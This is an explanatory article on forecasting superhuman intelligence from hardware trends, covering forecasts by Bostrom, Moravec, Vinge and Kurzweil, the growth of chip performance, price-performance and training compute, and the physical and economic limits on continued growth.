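# Forecasting Superhuman Minds from Trends in Computing Power and Biotechnology

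## The argument and its parts

Since the 1960s, some statisticians, roboticists and philosophers have argued that technology will produce minds more capable than any human mind, and that we can estimate roughly when. Most start from computing power, which has grown exponentially for decades. The human brain does only a finite amount of processing, so machines should match it at some point. Some writers add biotechnology, because genetics, drugs or implants might raise human intelligence directly, and machines might incorporate living neural tissue. The argument combines claims about hardware, neuroscience, software and evolution, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

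Forecasts distinguish two levels of intelligence above the human level. A superhuman system is any system, whether artificial, biological or a hybrid of living neural tissue and electronics, that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is a much stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people, so a chess program does not qualify. The definition also excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do some things no individual can but are not single intellects and perform many tasks worse than one person would. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured cortical tissue (brain cells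 grown outside a body).

### Reading a date off a trend

In the numerical core of the argument, a forecaster measures how fast computing power is growing, estimates how much a human-level mind needs, and calculates when computing power will reach that amount.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Older papers use "ops" (operations per second) or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). These are not quite equivalent to FLOP/s, but the difference seldom matters in estimates this rough. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is three orders of magnitude above 10^14. The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it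 takes to double.

Call the computation available today C, the computation needed N and the doubling time d. After t years the available computation has grown to C × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives

t = d × log2(N/C)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings that separate what exists from what the task requires.

Bostrom's paper is a good worked example because it states every input. C is 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997. For N, Bostrom took 10^17 operations per second, assuming that a machine would have to simulate each neuron individually. The ratio is about 67,000, or 16 doublings. For d, he used Moore's law, which usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Bostrom applied the name to processor speed, with a doubling time of 18 months, and added that the latest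 data pointed to 12. Sixteen doublings would take 24 years at the 18-month rate and 16 years at the 12-month rate.

Bostrom also used a lower threshold of 10^14, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had derived from the retina. The table lists the formula's results next to the dates in the paper.

| Operations per second needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Date from the formula | Date in the paper |
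|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 12 months | 6.1 | start of 2004 | 2004 |
| 10^14 | 18 months | 6.1 | start of 2007 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 12 months | 16.0 | start of 2014 | about 2015 |
| 10^17 | 18 months | 16.0 | start of 2022 | about 2024 |

The printed dates for the higher threshold are a year or two too late. Using seventeen doublings instead of sixteen would explain most of the error, so the cause is probably rounding.

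Because of the logarithm, even large errors in N or C change the date only modestly. A tenfold error in either moves it by 3.3 doublings, which is about three years at the faster rate and five at the slower one, so people who disagree a thousandfold about the brain can still put the date within 10 or 15 years of each other. The date is much more sensitive to d. If the doubling time stretched to four years, Bostrom's sixteen doublings would take 64 years, and if growth stopped short of N, there would be no date at all. Bostrom gave Moore's law little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. Both dates for the higher threshold therefore fall outside the period for which he was willing to rely on the trend.

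These dates for C refer to the best experimental supercomputers in the world, and Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had machines of that class. He forecast the software separately, with what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscience would reveal enough of the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years.

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the lower threshold of 10^14 within the predicted window. He also noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. The threshold may have been too low, or the necessary programs may have been missing; the outcome fits either explanation. This is awkward for the method, because a forecaster can explain away almost any miss by raising N. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that the paper had set out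 a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century, and he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Where the forecasts came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest and vaguest of the well-known dates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so that it could improve on itself.

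*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) combines the trend, the threshold and the date. Moravec estimated the processing power of the human nervous system from both the workload of the visual system and the rate at which neurons can change state. Both estimates were roughly a million times the power of the PDP-10, the mainframe that AI laboratories then used. A million dollars would buy about a thousand small machines, each nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, which left a thousandfold gap. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate closing the gap would take fifteen years. Moravec expected a boom in microprocessors to cut the cost a hundredfold in the first five years, and so predicted that a million dollars would buy human equivalence within ten years, by about 1986.

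Decades later, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traced how the estimate had changed. The threshold rose from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s, while the predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Most of the delay came from assuming a smaller budget. Over the same period, the machine Moravec had in mind went from a national project costing a few billion dollars to a personal computer costing $1,000. At an 18-month doubling time, cutting the budget by a factor of a few million adds more than thirty years, while the hundredfold rise in N adds about ten. Moravec (1998) explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that nobody would tie up a 20-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human when there are millions of inexpensive real ones.

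The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the hardware trend. He acknowledged that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay has no calculation like Bostrom's, but it reports how widely experts disagreed. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and another suspected they might be ten orders short. Ten orders of magnitude is 33 doublings, or fifty years at 18 months each. Vinge thought that in that case chip design would become too complex to automate and hardware progress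 would level off first, so the event might never happen. A large enough error in N can therefore undermine d as well.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. Software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil set the "Singularity", a transformation of human life through merging with machines, at 2045. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), that is when the computing hardware produced in a single year will have a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. By Kurzweil's figures, a year's production would already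 match the capacity of all those brains in the early 2030s. AI Impacts could find no reason why the disruption should wait for the extra factor of a billion, and there does not seem to be one, so the 2045 date is much less well supported than the 2029 date. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

### More than one route

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

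- Developers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might come to function as one such mind.
- The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but it is one only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. The essay says that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in a later reprint Vinge added that the fourth does too, though indirectly. A long stall in computing would therefore slow all four. Failure to find the right software would badly hurt the first route but hardly affect the biological one. Vinge also suspected that amplifying people would be easier than building a mind from nothing,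 because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

Others expect less from biology. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, judged that physical and biological limits probably prevent runaway growth through drugs or genetic engineering. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits. Both objections concern open-ended growth, so they still allow for a person, or a brain with implants, somewhat more intelligent than anyone alive now, which is all the term "superhuman system" requires. Chalmers fixed the human baseline at present-day standards and counted brains with electronic parts as artificial, so that claims about such cases would not be true or false by definition.

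### From a matching machine to superintelligence

Even a correct date for brain-equivalent hardware would leave much of the argument for superintelligence to be made, and Chalmers divided the rest into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that this AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The amplification premise is that this second AI will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All three premises are conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to go on, or deliberate prevention.

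The formula bears on only part of the first premise. Chalmers defended all three premises but dismissed hardware extrapolation as a guide to timing, because he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to the right algorithms. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100. Optimists, as Hutter described them, believed that a single computer would match the brain in 20 to 30 years and that software would "not lag far behind". Much of the disagreement about dates is over how far software will lag behind hardware.

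The disagreement goes back to 1976, when John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* within weeks of Moravec's essay. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. On that view, N depends on the program rather than on the brain, and a better program lowers it. But McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

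### What the argument has to assume

To get from a hardware trend to a superhuman mind with a date attached, a forecaster has to assume a good deal:

1. Computing power goes on doubling at something like its past rate until it reaches the threshold, and somebody pays for a machine of the necessary size.
2. The brain's work is computation of a kind that ordinary hardware can reproduce, and estimates of its rate are right to within a few orders of magnitude. Bostrom, for one, simply assumed that quantum effects in neurons play no relevant part.
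3. The programs arrive with the hardware or not long after it.
4. If nobody can work out those programs from theory or neuroscience, an automated search modelled on natural selection can find them at a cost that people can afford. This presupposes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence.
5. On the biological routes, genetic methods or links between neurons and electronics can lift a mind above the present human range, and can do so soon enough to matter beside progress in AI.
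6. Human intelligence is not close to a ceiling, and each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next system.
7. No disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban interrupts the work.

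## How fast computing power has grown

Like Bostrom, other writers have used the name "Moore's law" for more than transistor counts. They have applied it to the speed of processors, the price of computing and the energy that computing needs. For decades these quantities improved at similar rates, so it hardly mattered which one a forecaster meant. Since the early 2000s their rates have diverged, and the AI industry has added two faster trends.

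| Quantity | What it counts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Components on one chip | 1 year until the mid-1970s, then about 2 years |
| Power density | Heat per unit of chip area | Roughly constant until the early or mid-2000s |
| Energy efficiency | Computations per kilowatt-hour at full load | 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, but 2.6 years after 2000 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Peak speed per dollar | 1.7 years since 2023 |
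| Computing power sold | Combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter | 9 months since 2024 |
| Training compute | Operations used to train a leading language model | 5.2 months since 2020 |

Closing a thousandfold gap, or ten doublings, takes 20 years at the two-year rate for transistors, 17 years at the rate for price-performance, and a little over four years at the rate for training compute.

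### Transistors, heat and energy

Gordon Moore was directing research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which was concerned with manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. So at any given time, one number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, expected about 1,000 in 1970, and predicted 65,000 by 1975, assuming it doubled every year. His trend line ran through just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

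Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into its causes. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fit 32 times as many components into the same area, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", much of which involved wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore thought that such cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components every 1.7 years over those 16 years, and Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

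The revised forecast was fairly accurate. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) reported in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the transistor counts of microprocessors doubled every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. Intel's chief executives have since described a slower pace, with doubling about every two and a half years in 2015 and about every three in 2023. The earlier growth was regular partly because chip engineers used Moore's law as a target. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) questioned the law's reputation for stability, since Moore had revised the rate after only ten years.

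More transistors are useful only if the chip can get rid of their heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking transistors that solved this problem. Suppose that engineers reduce every dimension, and the voltage, to 0.7 of its former value. Each transistor then takes up half the area. It also switches in 0.7 of the time, so it can run about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage and the switching frequency:

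0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) ≈ 0.5

A transistor that uses half the power in half the area produces the same heat per unit area. Without this property, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026).

While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of chips had more and faster transistors, so computer performance grew faster than transistor counts. Koomey and colleagues found that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. This 18-month doubling is the "Moore's law" that Bostrom and many others used, although Moore never stated it.

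The scaling broke down because very small transistors leak current even when they are off, which prevented engineers from lowering the voltage any further. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds much and instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip. The speed of a single core improved by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, and 7% a year from 2011 to 2018, which is a doubling time of ten years. The 18-month trend is therefore over for programs that have to run one step after another. Most of the slowdown did not affect AI, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that thousands of small arithmetic units can do at the same time.

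Energy efficiency has the longest record of these trends. Koomey and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of computations a machine can perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour. From 1946, when the US government unveiled the electronic computer ENIAC, to 2009, efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now called Koomey's law. In the vacuum-tube years up to 1958 it doubled faster, every 1.35 years, so the trend began well before the microchip.

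The energy efficiency of computing has improved more slowly since 2000 than the long-run average suggests. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reexamined the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly match this slower trend. Efficiency improves about 83-fold in a decade at the old rate and about 14-fold at the newer one. Koomey attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dated to around 2000, though other accounts put it in the mid-2000s.

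### What a dollar buys

In 1976, Moravec extrapolated a fall in prices that doubles the computing a dollar buys about every 18 months. The most detailed figures for the chips that now run AI come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

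Epoch AI builds this figure from sales of 24 kinds of chip between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chips. A chip that sells in huge numbers therefore counts for more than a better one that few people buy. "Performance" is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. A chip that doubles its speed merely by halving the precision of its arithmetic gets no credit for it. The prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip or module without the server around it.

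On this measure, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. That is growth of 40% a year between those two points. The 49% figure comes from fitting a curve to all twelve quarters.

Nearly all of the rise came after the middle of 2024. Until then, buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024, and price-performance grew by 6% a year. The two main chips in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, offered roughly 1.7 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the 2025 price. By the last quarter of 2025, they accounted for almost four fifths of spending. Price-performance roughly doubled each year while buyers were switching to them.

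The 49% is thus an average over one long pause and one big jump, and anyone measuring in mid-2024 would have found almost no growth. A longer comparison makes the figure more believable. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, so it provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar. That is also growth of 49% a year over nine years.

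Profit margins affect the figure too. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes a high margin, and counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their suppliers. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would rise without any improvement in engineering.

Even so, the trend that Moravec extrapolated has slowed only a little, from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 1.7. At late-2025 prices, $1,000 worth of AI chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Moravec had expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 around 2030. This comparison favors the chips, because the $1,000 excludes the rest of the computer and the speed is a peak rating.

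A peak rating is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. In practice, the units often wait for numbers from memory or other chips, and software rarely divides the work perfectly. The loss of speed depends on the AI model, the task and the network that connects the chips, so no single correction works for every case.

Peak ratings can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that, by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and communication had apparently limited the older chips, so improvements in both added more useful speed than the peak ratings show.

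### How much the industry buys

Total computing power also depends on how many chips people buy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures this total in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI infers them from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. The upper end of most of its uncertainty intervals is about twice the lower end.

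The computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown but could not rule out chance, or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. It estimates that the total computing power of all available Nvidia chips, not just new sales, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

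SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data center. Its estimated capacity is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10^21 operations per second at peak. Epoch AI estimates the size of most such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, and found that the record capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. That rate is based on about ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

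Colossus 2 is nominally two billion times as fast as the 1997 supercomputer from which Bostrom started. That is 31 doublings in 29 years, or one every 11 months, which is faster than either of Bostrom's two rates. But the two speeds are not directly comparable, because supercomputer ratings traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which take far more circuitry to multiply than 8-bit ones, and a data center does not necessarily work on one problem as a single machine.

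The budgets also differ. Blackwell chips cost roughly $13,000 per H100-equivalent, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents cost about $20 billion, excluding servers, buildings and power. That is a thousand times the price of the supercomputer that Moravec thought too valuable to use for one artificial human.

### Training compute and the money behind it

Training compute has grown fastest. It is the total computation used to train one model, so it rises when developers use more chips, use better chips or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In Epoch AI's data, the image-recognition network AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012, and the language model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26.

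This trend shows no clear break. Training compute for a broader set of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI, in an earlier analysis covering the period to May 2024, recommended a rate of four- to fivefold. These figures measure only the number of operations, so they leave out algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

The amount of computation a developer can buy is the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so the growth rates multiply too. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year:

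3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI observes. Spending contributes 1.8 doublings a year and price-performance 0.6, so about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending. Longer training runs count as spending, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

The fit is somewhat lucky, because the training-compute trend starts in 2020, the price-performance trend starts in 2023, and Epoch AI does not give a period for the rise in costs. But the conclusion does not depend on an exact match. Across the 90% interval for price-performance, the product stays between 4.8 and 5.8, and spending remains by far the larger factor.

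Chip sales provide a separate check. Spending on the 24 kinds of chip rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold. Spending again accounts for three quarters of the doublings in computing power. These figures slightly overstate the rise in spending because Epoch AI's data for some chip designers start only in 2024.

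Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These sums include running models for customers as well as training them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that using more hardware has contributed most to the growth in training compute since 2018, ahead of longer training and better chips.

Most of the recent growth comes from buying more hardware. Moravec and Kurzweil instead extrapolated the steady fall in the price of computing, which makes a machine of a given power affordable to more people even if nobody's budget grows. Growth in spending depends on how much money investors and customers will provide and whether suppliers can deliver enough chips and electricity. If training budgets stopped rising and price-performance kept improving at its present rate, training compute would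 grow by about half each year. A tenfold increase, which now takes 17 months, would take almost six years.

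## Whether hardware growth can continue

A forecast of continued hardware growth may depend on transistors shrinking, computing getting cheaper, or the world's total computing power increasing. Any of these trends could stop while the others continued. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer roughly twice the performance per dollar of the H100, although TSMC makes both chips and uses a refined version of the same manufacturing process for Blackwell. The possible obstacles range from fixed physical limits to budgets that companies can raise if their investors agree.

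### What the laws of physics allow

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. To erase it, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the entropy of the bit by

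k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2

The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling, so the surroundings must gain at least this much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which means that

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 joules, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

In present chips, switching a single logic gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, according to figures collected by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. That is between 35,000 and 35 million times Landauer's minimum.

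Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy it needs, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration takes at least as much energy as this saves. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum at −269°C, roughly 4 kelvin. A refrigerator has to pump the heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect one needs about 74 joules of work for each joule it removes at 4 kelvin. This brings the minimum total energy back to kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin. Real refrigerators need much more work.

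Reversible computing can get around the limit, because Landauer's argument covers only operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so it destroys information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proved that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. Works in Progress' *computers of the future* describes how the machine computes a result, copies it, and then runs the calculation backward to its starting state, recovering the energy. Only erasing the copy has to use energy. No commercial AI chip works this way, and Ho and colleagues note that ordinary chips would need substantial redesign to do so.

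Physics limits speed as well. A quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in 2000, applied this to an "ultimate laptop" of one kilogram that could use all its mass as energy. By E = mc², it has 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so its top speed is

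2 × 9.0 × 10^16 / (π × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

Splitting the work among more processors does not raise this total, because each one then has less energy and runs more slowly.

The H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 35 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit. Closing that gap would take 118 doublings, or 177 years at one doubling every 18 months. The limit applies to any possible design, and Lloyd had no design that would approach it. Ordinary computers cannot draw on the energy in the mass of their own particles, and they use billions of electrons to register one bit.

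### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Almost all chips use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor circuits, or CMOS, which store each bit as electric charge and turn most of its energy into heat whenever the bit changes. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such circuits could ever become. They split the energy of one arithmetic operation into a part for switching transistors and a part for charging the wires between them:

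E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire, and Q is the heat from each switch. L is the average length of the wires, C is their capacitance per unit length, and V is the voltage.

Each quantity has a range. Q runs from 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, at least ten times Landauer's minimum, because a bit has to withstand random thermal motion without flipping. N runs from 30 to 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers. At the middle of all the ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. The researchers drew many random combinations from the ranges and found a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule.

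The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the estimated ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs 1.4 × 10^12. Efficiency could therefore improve 207-fold before reaching the estimated ceiling, but there is about an even chance that the true ceiling is lower.

A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, so at that rate chips would reach the ceiling around 2043. One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of five either way, which moves the date to about 2036 or 2049. These are the most relevant physical dates for a forecaster because, unlike Lloyd's date, they fall within a working lifetime.

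The estimate may be too optimistic, because it mainly counts wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, more than thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation. But the estimate also excludes reversible circuits, optical links and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which could do better.

### What engineers expect from the next chips

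Lloyd noted in 2000 that two more decades of the prevailing trend would bring computers to the scale of individual atoms. Progress fell far short of that, and the H100 has only one transistor per 10,000 square nanometers of chip, the area of a square about 400 silicon atoms across. Names such as "2 nm" don't indicate transistor size. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* explains that such names once matched the dimensions of a transistor, but the industry kept reducing the number in the name after transistors stopped shrinking as fast.

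A 2022 international industry roadmap, cited by Ho and colleagues, projects that the distance between neighboring transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. If the other dimension of the transistor shrank by the same proportion, a given area would hold 1.6 times as many transistors, compared with 180 times as many if the number doubled every two years.

A new transistor design greatly reduced leaking current, which had looked like the most serious barrier. In the early 2000s, the industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current much better. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts while idle at the leakage rates of older transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs,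 a reduction by a factor of roughly 50,000.

Voltage and wire capacitance have been harder to reduce. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it twelvefold. But transistors at 0.2 volts are slow and hard to turn fully off, and the roadmap projects 0.6 volts, which would save only about a quarter. The capacitance of a given length of wire did not fall between 2007 and 2022.

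TSMC's A14 process illustrates the gains a new generation of chips now brings. TSMC promised up to 15% more speed at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed, than N2, which entered volume production in late 2025. It also promised over 20% more logic circuits in a given area. In July 2026 the company confirmed that volume production would start in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). By then the stated gains were slightly lower, at 10–15% for speed, 25–30% for power and nearly 20% for density (*TSMC A14 Chips Mass Production by 2028*, 2026). In November, Shilov (2026) reported 14% more speed or 23% less power relative to an improved version of N2, in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*.

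A 20% gain in three years amounts to a doubling every 11 years. An energy saving of 25–30% in three years amounts to a doubling of efficiency every six or seven years, much slower than the recent trend of a doubling every 2.6 or 2.7 years. If designers take the extra speed, power per circuit doesn't fall, so a chip with 20% more circuits in the same area produces about 20% more heat per square millimeter. Under Dennard scaling, that figure would have stayed constant.

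Static memory cells, which AI chips need close to their arithmetic units, have shrunk even less than logic. They are the same size in TSMC's main 3 nm process as in its 5 nm process. But Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* cites a reported goal of cutting the cell's area by more than 19% in the planned A14 process.

The slowdown is visible in finished products. In *What's next for computing?* (October 2026), Koomey compared transistor counts on general-purpose processors up to 2025 with a doubling every two years and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data came from a collection that Koomey's firm and MIT released the next month.

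### Research, factories and electricity

Improving chips has also become more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each of the roughly 21 doublings in between needed about 14% more research than the one before, and the industry sustained Moore's law for so long by adding researchers.

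Chip factories have also become more expensive. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, and in 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three in Arizona at more than $65 billion. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new process such as A14, building the factories and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度* (2026).

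These costs can cancel the savings from fitting more transistors on a chip. If a process fits 20% more transistors into an area that costs 20% more to make, each transistor costs the same as before. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that manufacturing cost per unit area has risen, and says that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking transistors "have nearly stopped". Much of the recent gain in price-performance must therefore have come from better use of transistors.

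Spending on data centers has grown much faster than the chips have improved. Six of the biggest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set in 2025, according to an October article in MIT Technology Review that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized. Such growth cannot last long, because five more annual doublings would bring their yearly spending to $22 trillion, nearly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year.

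Electricity restricts the industry more through supply than through price. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at its full 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price. But the price of electricity still limits how cheap computing can become. At the CMOS ceiling, a dollar's worth of electricity would pay for about 10^22 operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 running at peak for five years provides about 5 × 10^18 per dollar, counting both chip and power. So even if future chips cost nothing, computing could become only about 2,200 times cheaper than it was with the H100, unless electricity became cheaper or engineers moved beyond CMOS. Growing at 49% a year, price-performance would reach that limit in 19 years.

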